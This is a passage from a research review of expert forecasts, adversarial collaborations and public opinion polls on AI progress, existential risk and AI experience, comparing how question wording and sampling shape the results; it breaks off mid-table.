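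One question with a later deadline was whether the economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median worried participant gave this a 43% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 2%. It was by far the most informative question for the worried group, although growth over 4% in the 2020s was uninformative for its median member. Some people might find a boom reassuring. One worried participant said that if humanity had survived a year of such growth, advanced AI would have arrived without killing everyone, and the risk would then be lower.

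### Beliefs about the longer run

The sceptics and the worried participants largely agreed that AI will become very capable this century. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant saw an 88% chance. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

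Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap in risk estimates to four expectations:

- how long it will take AI to go from matching people at most work to far surpassing them at everything
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every human will remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The first expectation is about the pace of AI progress, and the others mostly concern safety and control. The researchers don't say how much of the gap each expectation explains. The difficulty of killing everyone can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups still gave very different chances, 32% and 1%, that AI would kill over 60% of humanity by 2100.

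The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a median 40% chance of a set of very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The sceptics gave 30%. This question covered milder disasters as well as a longer period, so differing views about timing can't fully explain the near-agreement. Still, a median of 30% makes it hard to describe the sceptics as confident that AI will be safe.

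These forecasts rested on different ways of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. Sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous AI would do more to change their minds than theory would. If so, evidence from real systems is more likely than further debate to settle the dispute, but much of that evidence may arrive late.

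### Question trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for decisive questions by interviewing people separately. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events, in which each branch ends with the risk a person would see if the events along it came true. The study went as follows:

1. Interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
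2. Each interviewee named an event, at least 10% likely, that would raise this probability a great deal, usually by 2030. They then imagined it had happened and named another for about 2050, and often a third for 2070.
3. The research team turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions.
4. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views ranked the questions on their behalf. The team used both sets of answers to choose a shortlist.
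5. The superforecasters and 11 worried experts gave more careful forecasts on the shortlist.

The team then ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn about the risk from the answer. In the formula below, U is extinction caused by AI, c is the event in the question, and "ln" is the natural logarithm:

value of information = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

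D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p. The formula averages this distance over the two possible answers. McCaslin's team divided this average by what someone with the same starting forecast would learn from finding out for certain whether AI causes extinction, which is the most they could learn. A score of 5% means the answer should remove a twentieth of the person's uncertainty.

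The expected shift in percentage points is easier to work out. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, and thinks that an event with a 30% chance would raise it to 25%. To be consistent, their risk if the event doesn't happen must be

(10% − 0.3 × 25%) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 3.6%

The event would therefore raise their estimate by 15 points, and its absence would lower the estimate by about 6.4. The expected size of the shift is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 6.4, or about 9 percentage points. On McCaslin's measure, this question scores about 15%, which is higher than the average score of any question in the study.

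The two measures can give very different impressions when the risk is small. One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and would have raised it to 10% after an event with a 0.5% chance of happening. The expected shift is only about 0.1 percentage points, but the question scores 25% on the other measure because that unlikely event accounts for half of the superforecaster's total risk. The event would matter to someone deciding which warning signs to watch for, though someone predicting how public debate will develop over the next few years could mostly ignore it.

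### What the trees ranked highest

On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at 16.8% and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The table shows their average scores for eight of the questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, housing or the internet | 3.6% | 1.3% |
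| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts think that extinction-level germs will become cheap to make | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no highly capable AI system is reliably aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |
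| By 2040, machines match human intelligence | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The superforecasters learned most from questions about visible harm, and the experts from questions about alignment. But the rankings of the questions are uncertain. One superforecaster gave a score of 25% to the question about AI systems that shut people out of ordinary life. Without that answer, the question's average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%, below four other questions due by 2030. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions within either group.

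The result on timing is firmer. The experts' questions due between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.6% for those due by 2030. The experts seem to expect little of their uncertainty to disappear this decade.

McCaslin's team also compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due by 2030, theirs were about nine times as informative to the superforecasters. The comparison favours the questions from the interviews, because the same superforecasters had helped choose the shortlist, while the team chose the rival questions mainly for their popularity. Even so, popular questions about whether AI would make films or beat people at chess scored almost nothing. People who follow such milestones may be learning about the pace of AI but not much about its danger.

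Seven superforecasters later considered four of the warning signs together. Their average estimate was by then 0.94%, up from the earlier survey because two of them had raised their own estimates roughly fourfold. If none of the four signs occurred, the average would fall to about a third of that. If all four did, it would be almost 11 times as high, or about 10%, which is still below the 16.8% at which the experts had started.

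### Would AI that does AI research settle it?

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, on whether AI systems that automate AI research would greatly speed up progress. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting.

The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

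| Median chance of this threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outdoes human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap shrinks from 12 points to 2.5, so this looks like a much better crux than any in the debate about existential catastrophe. A high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would give both groups little new information, because many respondents already expected AI to achieve one by 2027. But the table covers only the case in which AI succeeds at the month-long projects. If it failed, a consistent superforecaster would have to go below 8%, and the gap might widen. The question's usefulness therefore depends on how likely AI is to succeed.

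The respondents also considered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use in a single year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

As with Karger's economists, some of this disagreement about effects may really be about how capable the AI would be. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. METR calls the evidence only suggestive, and so few people took part that replacing a couple of them could have changed the medians.

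### How much a few people can show

The adversarial collaboration's organisers chose its 22 participants because their views were far apart, so the group can't represent AI researchers or forecasters and wasn't meant to. The gap between participants' views isn't evidence of how common either view is. The group also leaves out people in between, such as the typical ESPAI respondent, who gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance and might find quite different questions decisive.

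The way participants were selected also makes the causes of their disagreement hard to separate. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the worried participants were specialists in AI or its risks. Their estimates could differ because of what they know, how they were trained or whom they trust, or because the organisers picked them for their estimates.

The two largest projects both found that sceptics care most about concrete harm and that worried people care most about alignment. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight superforecasters who rated the tree questions had been in the adversarial collaboration, and the experts came from its list of possible participants.

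However, no short questionnaire could have collected the same information. All of ESPAI took less time to complete than McCaslin's team suggested for a single question on their shortlist. Conditional forecasts are also easy to get wrong. Even superforecasters often began by giving a higher probability to an event and extinction both happening than to extinction itself, which is impossible. The survey software flagged these answers for correction.

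A small group can find questions that few people had thought to ask, but it is too small to measure well how many people would change their minds over them. The sensible next step is to put the best few questions to a panel as large as LEAP, with enough time to consider each one. That would show whether people with views in the middle care about the same warning signs, and whether any ranking of the questions holds up when a single respondent can't determine the result.

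### Arguments from a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied disagreement about AI without recruiting participants, by analysing what guests said on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and 2026. They used several language models to split each guest's argument into separate claims and add the unstated claims it depended on. The models then paired optimists with pessimists, found where they contradicted each other, and set aside disagreements that merely followed from others.

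The table breaks down the remaining disagreements by kind of claim. The "expected" columns show what each share would have been if people had disagreed about each kind of claim in proportion to how often they made it.

| Kind of claim | Existential risk | Expected | Jobs | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and their effects | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
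| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

In one pair, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun called catastrophic risks overstated and manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. In a third debate, about AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, because guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. The sample was too small to confirm this difference between topics.

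Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration, like their own study, found disputes about causes and forecasts rather than morals. This agreement is useful because the two studies used such different methods. But the guests of one podcast are a narrow sample. People also often leave their values unstated, so Koçak's result depends on how well the models inferred them. The study's five kinds of claim, which also include definitions, don't include a separate category for disagreement about how far to trust theoretical arguments, one of the main differences that Rosenberg's team noticed.

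The categories also don't match the steps from AI capabilities to overall results. For example, predictions that superintelligence will arrive soon and that displaced workers will find new jobs both count as forecasts. The analysis therefore supports the view that evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute, but it can't show whether that evidence should come from AI laboratories or the labour market.

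### An audience before and after a talk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after.

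Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain them. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
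|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

An hour with one speaker thus moved newcomers by more points than eight weeks of debate moved the median participant in either of Rosenberg's groups. The differences by familiarity suggest that this is because people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. The drop among experts is weak evidence because it comes from only two people.

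The survey can't show how strongly the same event would affect a typical audience. The attendees had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After listening to Soares, some may have felt that a higher number was expected of them, though their answers were anonymous. There was no comparison group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares didn't ask which arguments had changed people's minds, so the results show who is open to persuasion but not which questions their views depend on. A second survey some months later, and a similar event with a sceptical speaker, would help show whether newcomers had reached a settled view or had moved towards the last speaker they heard.

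## Opinion polls of the public, and the same questions put to experts

The people at the Harvard event had chosen to hear a talk about human extinction. Opinion pollsters instead try to question a sample that resembles the whole adult population. Most of their questions about AI are about attitudes, such as how worried people are, whether AI is advancing too fast, or whether they approve of a policy. Pollsters seldom ask what people find hard to predict or how sure they are of their answers.

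Polls therefore give only indirect evidence of the public's uncertainty. This evidence comes from "not sure" answers, middle options such as "equally positive and negative", and what people say in their own words.

Poll results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and excludes every poll that used a panel anyone can join. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3% agreed.

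### People who answer "not sure"

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 American adults. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew asked a similar question in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), and a Fox News poll asked registered voters one in January. The AP-NORC figures in the table come from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

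| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | about 4% |

The share answering "too fast" is almost the same in the AP-NORC and Pew polls, but the unsure share is 1% in AP-NORC's and 16% in Pew's. Pew listed "not sure" as an answer, and AP-NORC apparently did not. Nearly all of the difference comes from "about right" and "too slow", which together drew 35% in the AP-NORC poll and 21% in Pew's. Many people who accept the current pace when they have to choose may have no opinion about it, while those who say AI is moving too fast seem to really hold that view.

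The two polls also differed in date and wording, so comparing them isn't a proper test of the effect of the "not sure" option. Smaller differences can move results by several points. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 9–11 May, 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. About three weeks later, on a similar question, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of Independents thought so, which means the overall share must have been below 71%.

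Published poll figures may not show how many people said they don't know. According to Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about AI* (2026), if a question does not offer "not sure", Pew counts telephone respondents who say they don't know as giving no answer. This category also includes people who refused to answer and people who skipped the question online.

Polls can also record few "don't know" answers when respondents know little about the subject. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 53% of American adults felt they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, yet between 1% and 7% gave no answer to each of its recurring questions about AI.

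People who answer "not sure" may have thought hard about AI and still be unable to tell how it will turn out, or they may have hardly thought about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) helps to separate these groups. It reports what 1,330 American adults, surveyed in February and March 2026, expected of AI's overall impact over the next ten years, according to how much they used AI.

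| | Positive | Negative | Equal | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 11% | 46% | 20% | 23% |
| Light users | 15% | 47% | 31% | 8% |
| Heavy users | 23% | 34% | 38% | 5% |

Non-users were more than four times as likely as heavy users to be unsure, which suggests that many "not sure" answers come from unfamiliarity. But heavy users were nearly twice as likely to expect equal good and harm. The share who chose neither direction, the sum of the last two columns, is 43% among non-users, 39% among light users and 43% among heavy users. Familiarity with AI seems to change how people express doubt more than whether they choose a direction. The groups may differ in other ways, such as age, and there were only 195 non-users, so a difference of a few points between them and the other groups would mean little.

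The share of people who are unsure also varies by subject, and these differences are the closest the polls come to ranking the public's uncertainties. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 10% were unsure how AI would affect the creative arts and 17% how it would affect the effectiveness of government. In Pew's February survey, 13% were unsure about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, and 19% about its impact on themselves. Fewer people expected a bad effect on their own lives (31%) than on society (40%).

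These differences are too small to identify a main source of doubt. They also don't measure the uncertainty of people who chose a positive or negative answer. A person who answers "somewhat negative" might think the chance that AI does more harm than good is 55% or 99%.

### What a middle answer can hide

All five of Roser's surveys found more Americans negative than positive about AI, but the margins varied widely. The table gives the results of three of them.

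| Question | Sample | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? (Pew, June 2026) | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| More harm or more good? (Gallup, May 2026) | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| More harm or more good in day-to-day life? (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 1,397 | 55% | none | 34% |

Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and just over half did. Quinnipiac's negative share is 16 points higher than Gallup's, and its positive share is 25 points higher. If the two samples had similar views, about 60% of people who would choose the middle answer, but pick a side when they have to, lean towards good. Pew's ratio of more than five negative answers to every positive one may therefore overstate the public's hostility. The comparison between Gallup and Quinnipiac is rough, because Quinnipiac asked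 people about their daily lives by telephone, while Gallup's survey was online.

Strong opinions are more one-sided. Roser also includes an October 2026 survey of 2,545 adults by the polling company Ipsos, in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and only 2% called it "extremely good".

Pew's question has a long enough history to show when people left the middle. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives these results:

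| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all of the change came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became widely known. (Pew worded the question somewhat differently in 2021, but the answers for 2021 and 2022 are nearly identical.) The public's answers barely moved between 2023 and 2026, even though AI advanced enormously. Most people's views of AI therefore don't seem to depend on how capable the next system is. The same may be true of researchers, whose hopes and fears in ESPAI changed little when their expected date for HLMI moved.

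People may choose the middle answer because they expect both great benefits and great harm, expect little of either, or would rather not think about it. Bao's survey of AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe, can distinguish some of these groups and also lets us compare scientists with the public.

| Type | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
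| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |

The first three types, who don't lean clearly for or against AI, make up 70% of both groups. But the largest type among scientists is "ambivalent", seeing high risks and high benefits, while the largest among the public is "ambiguous", which suggests no strong view of either. A poll with a single middle option would make the two groups look equally undecided. More information about AI might give an ambiguous person a view, but an ambivalent scientist already expects both high risks and high benefits, and would need to learn which will prevail.

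### Worry about human survival

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

Only 2% gave no answer to the question about humanity's survival, while 13% in the same poll offered no opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The likely reason for the difference is that the survival question was about how concerned people felt, which they can report even if they are very uncertain about what AI will do. Some may be concerned because they don't know whether AI is dangerous.

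Roser takes the result to mean that 73% of Americans believe AI poses a risk to human survival. That is probably true, but the result shows little about how large they think the risk is, since someone who puts it at 1% could reasonably be very concerned.

The figure is much lower when a poll asks about likelihood instead of concern. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. If both polls represent the country, at least 46% of Americans are concerned about a threat to human survival but don't think extinction is likely. The typical view would then be closer than the 73% suggests to that of an ESPAI respondent, who sees a small but real chance of disaster.

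Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. The title's "don't care" overstates this result, because voters could name only two issues, and some may have thought extinction distant or doubted that politicians could prevent it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for what the companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until the systems' safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

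Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing harm on their own. Fifty-two percent said humans, 33% said AI agents, and 12% gave no opinion. The AI researchers in the UCL survey also named misuse more often than loss of control.

### Outside the United States

Most of these polls are American, and Americans seem unusually gloomy about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In a 32-country survey that Ipsos published in 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* shows that most Americans think AI's effect on society today is mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive.

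However, feelings about AI in daily life are not forecasts. Someone in a fast-growing economy may like a chatbot and still have no opinion about AI in 2050. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier surveys, warns against generalising its findings to other parts of the world and notes that awareness of AI is still uneven, even where it is rising.

### In people's own words

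In the polls so far, the pollster decides what people can say they are worried or unsure about. Open-ended questions avoid this weakness. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* uses them to follow up Pew's question on concern and excitement, asking people what makes them more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, the consultancy Slingshot Strategies had people answer aloud and at whatever length they liked. It argues that multiple-choice questions reduce people's contradictions and mixed feelings to a single data point.

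Slingshot sells this kind of research, so its dismissal of multiple-choice questions deserves some caution, but Bao's results support the point about mixed feelings. Spoken answers could show, for example, whether someone who chooses a middle answer expects both a cure for cancer and mass unemployment, or has never thought about it.

Open-ended questions are less good at showing how common a doubt is. People mention what comes to mind, which may be whatever was in the news that week, and someone who doesn't mention jobs may still be very unsure about them. Analysts also have to sort the answers into categories, and the UCL survey showed that a worry can look rare or fairly common depending on whether they count related categories together.

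The answers also depend on the question, so asking people why they are concerned produces reasons for concern. To learn what the public is uncertain about, a pollster would have to ask something like "What would you most like to know about how AI will turn out?", and then ask whether the answer would change the person's view. LEAP comes closer to this when it asks its experts to explain their forecasts.

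### Are experts more hopeful, or just more certain?

In 2024 the Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts many of the same questions. It found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. It also found that 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life.

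The public was also less sure than the experts. According to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* (2025), 16% of the public and 6% of the experts answered "not sure" when asked about AI's impact on the country. But the two groups differ mainly in whether they expect that impact to be positive or negative. Even if every unsure member of the public had chosen "positive", the public's share of positive answers would have risen to only 33%.

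A low "not sure" share also does not prove that experts are confident. Many optimists in ESPAI still saw a real chance of disaster, and they would presumably have answered "somewhat positive" in Pew's survey.

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The results were similar to Pew's for experts but not for the public.

| Expecting a positive impact over 20 years | Experts | Public |
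|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 (impact on the United States) | 56% | 17% |
| Pew, February 2026 (impact on society) | not asked | 16% |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 (impact on the United States) | 57.5% | 42.0% |

The public's view can't have improved this much in the two months between Pew's second survey and LEAP's, especially as it had hardly changed in the previous year and a half. The difference must come mainly from the questionnaires or the samples.

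One possible cause is the list of answers. In Pew's February survey, 31% chose "equally positive and negative" and 13% chose "not sure", so 44% gave no direction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the share of LEAP respondents who answered "somewhat" or "very" positive, but its summary does not list the other options. Suppose LEAP offered no middle option and no "not sure". If Pew's 44% had then divided in the same way as people who gave a direction, the positive share would have been

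16 ÷ (16 + 40) ≈ 29%

To reach 42%, about 59% of them would have had to choose "positive". That is possible, since comparing Gallup and Quinnipiac suggests a figure of about 60%. But removing the middle option should also have made LEAP's experts look more positive than Pew's, and the two groups' results were almost the same. Either LEAP's experts are gloomier than Pew's, or the answer options were not so different.

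The samples are another possible cause. Pew recruits its panel at random, mostly by post. LEAP's public respondents agree to answer repeated, demanding questionnaires about AI, and not all of them answer every time. There were 1,400 at launch, but LEAP's *AI for Science* (2025) lists 1,022 for the second wave. Those who keep answering are probably more interested in AI than most people, and Annenberg's results suggest that this affects their answers. Among its heavy users of AI who gave a direction, 40% were positive, compared with 19% of non-users. A panel of keen AI users offered no middle option might therefore give a figure close to LEAP's 42%.

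Pew's figure is the better estimate for the American public because Pew used a random sample. Experts are more hopeful than the public in both studies, by 39 points in Pew's and about 16 in LEAP's, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

### Less powerful AI, and less good from it

LEAP, unlike Pew's survey, can show whether the public is gloomier than experts because it expects more powerful AI. On average, LEAP's public respondents expected AI to reach level 7.25 on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040, between the "technology of the decade" and the "technology of the century", while experts expected it to reach 8.06. The public's average had risen by only 0.07 in nine months.

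The public also expected slower progress. The median member of the public thought an AI model would first succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks in 2037, seven years after the median expert's date and nine years after the median superforecaster's. But the three groups gave almost the same forecast for the end of 2026, with medians between 3 and 3.5 hours for the longest tasks a model could complete 80% of the time.

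The public in this sample expects AI to be less capable and less important than the experts do, yet is also less hopeful about it. Different expectations about the pace of AI can't easily explain this, unless people think slow or mediocre AI would be worse for the country than very capable AI. The two groups seem to disagree more about how AI will affect people's lives than about its pace.

The same wave asked about four human abilities. The table shows the results for three of them.

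| Over the next 20 years, AI will make people | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Better at solving problems | 72.7% | 48.6% |
| Better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | 36.9% |
| Worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 66.7% |

Experts were about 20 points more hopeful than the public about people's ability to solve problems and make difficult decisions, but equally pessimistic about relationships. The public was almost evenly split on difficult decisions, with 39% expecting people to become worse at making them. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI's overall impact, with 69.8% optimistic, and only 50.9% of them expected relationships to suffer. Since they are less specialised in AI than the experts, knowledge of the technology can't be the only reason for optimism.

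### Where experts share the public's fears

The Pew Research Center found that experts and the public also agreed on some subjects. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on American elections over 20 years, while 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected harm. On the news people get, 56% of experts and 51% of the public expected a negative effect. Experts were more negative than the public on both subjects, so they aren't optimistic about everything. Opinions differed much more on arts and entertainment, where 48% of experts and 20% of the public expected a positive effect.

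The public was usually less sure of its predictions than the experts, and on some subjects about a quarter of the public answered "not sure". The two groups leaned the same way on elections and differed mainly in how many people predicted either benefit or harm, with 28% of the experts and 41% of the public predicting neither.

An older comparison by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, of views on AI's effects by 2040, found a similar pattern. Both the public and the experts expected AI to do more harm than good to politics and elections, basic human rights, and civility. The public was more worried than the experts about employment and about schools and colleges, but less worried about wealth inequality and people's relationships with one another.

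In Britain, O'Donovan and colleagues reused several questions from existing surveys to compare the public's answers with those of AI researchers. In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, 57% of the public thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 28% thought the risks were greater. The figures for researchers a year later were 87% and 9%. The remaining 15% of the public and 4% of researchers gave neither answer, and this 11-point gap is close to the one Pew found in "not sure" answers.

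The gap was widest on whether AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. In the same survey, 36% of the British public did not think it could, compared with less than 1% of researchers.

However, the public and the researchers chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social contact. O'Donovan and colleagues describe an "optimism gap" over benefits but relative consensus about harms.

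This consensus is partly a result of the method. People who tick items on the same list can agree only about dangers it includes, and ticking an item doesn't show how likely or serious they think it is. The researchers also came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public. O'Donovan's team found that researchers based in Britain didn't differ greatly from the others on the major issues, so nationality probably isn't distorting the comparison much.

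### Could an AI system have experiences?

If AI systems could feel pleasure or pain, a good overall outcome might have to include good lives for them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults on this subject. In the survey, subjective experience meant being able to perceive and feel things, such as sights, pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view.

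Unlike most pollsters, they asked for probabilities and also for respondents' confidence in their own forecasts. The table gives the medians.

| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that one will never exist | 10% | 25% |
| Confidence in own forecasts (0–100%) | 51% | 52% |

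Dreksler's team found no significant difference between the two groups' forecasts of when such a system would exist, but the public gave a significantly higher chance that it would never exist. Forecasts varied far more within each group than between the groups. The standard deviation of the probabilities for 2034 was about 32 percentage points in both groups, while the medians were five points apart.

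The first three rows come from respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years. A second group gave years for fixed probabilities, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. The second group could not answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues think may have made their dates too early.

Both groups were about equally confident, although the public was more often unsure in Pew's survey. One explanation is that AI researchers know more than other people about what AI systems can do, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a system has experiences. The median respondent in each group gave only a 60% chance that people could tell if an AI system had experiences. People will eventually be able to check experts' forecasts of economic growth against official statistics, but they may still not know whether any AI system has experiences even after one does.

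The survey also shows that groups with similar forecasts can favor very different policies, as economists and the public did on a federal job guarantee. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Among researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. Two thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers were evenly split. Part of the reason may be that 59% of the public, compared with 46% of researchers, thought AI systems with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

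## Randomised tests of question wording

Two polls may give different answers because of their wording, their dates or the people who took part. Split-sample tests isolate the effect of wording, and ESPAI has included them in all three of its published rounds.

### Every task or every job

ESPAI asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labour (FAOL). HLMI requires unaided machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than people, while FAOL exists "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do them better and more cheaply than people. ESPAI told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an inherent advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

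| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap | 75 years | 104 years | 69 years |

If a job is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every job, so full automation of labour (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But respondents in all three rounds put FAOL decades later. The gap is much smaller for the earliest plausible dates. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037.

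The published dates come from curves that Grace's team fitted to each person's answers and then averaged. The gap also appears in the answers themselves, which Adamczewski lists. Each respondent gave either three numbers of years or three probabilities. The table shows the medians for 2023.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
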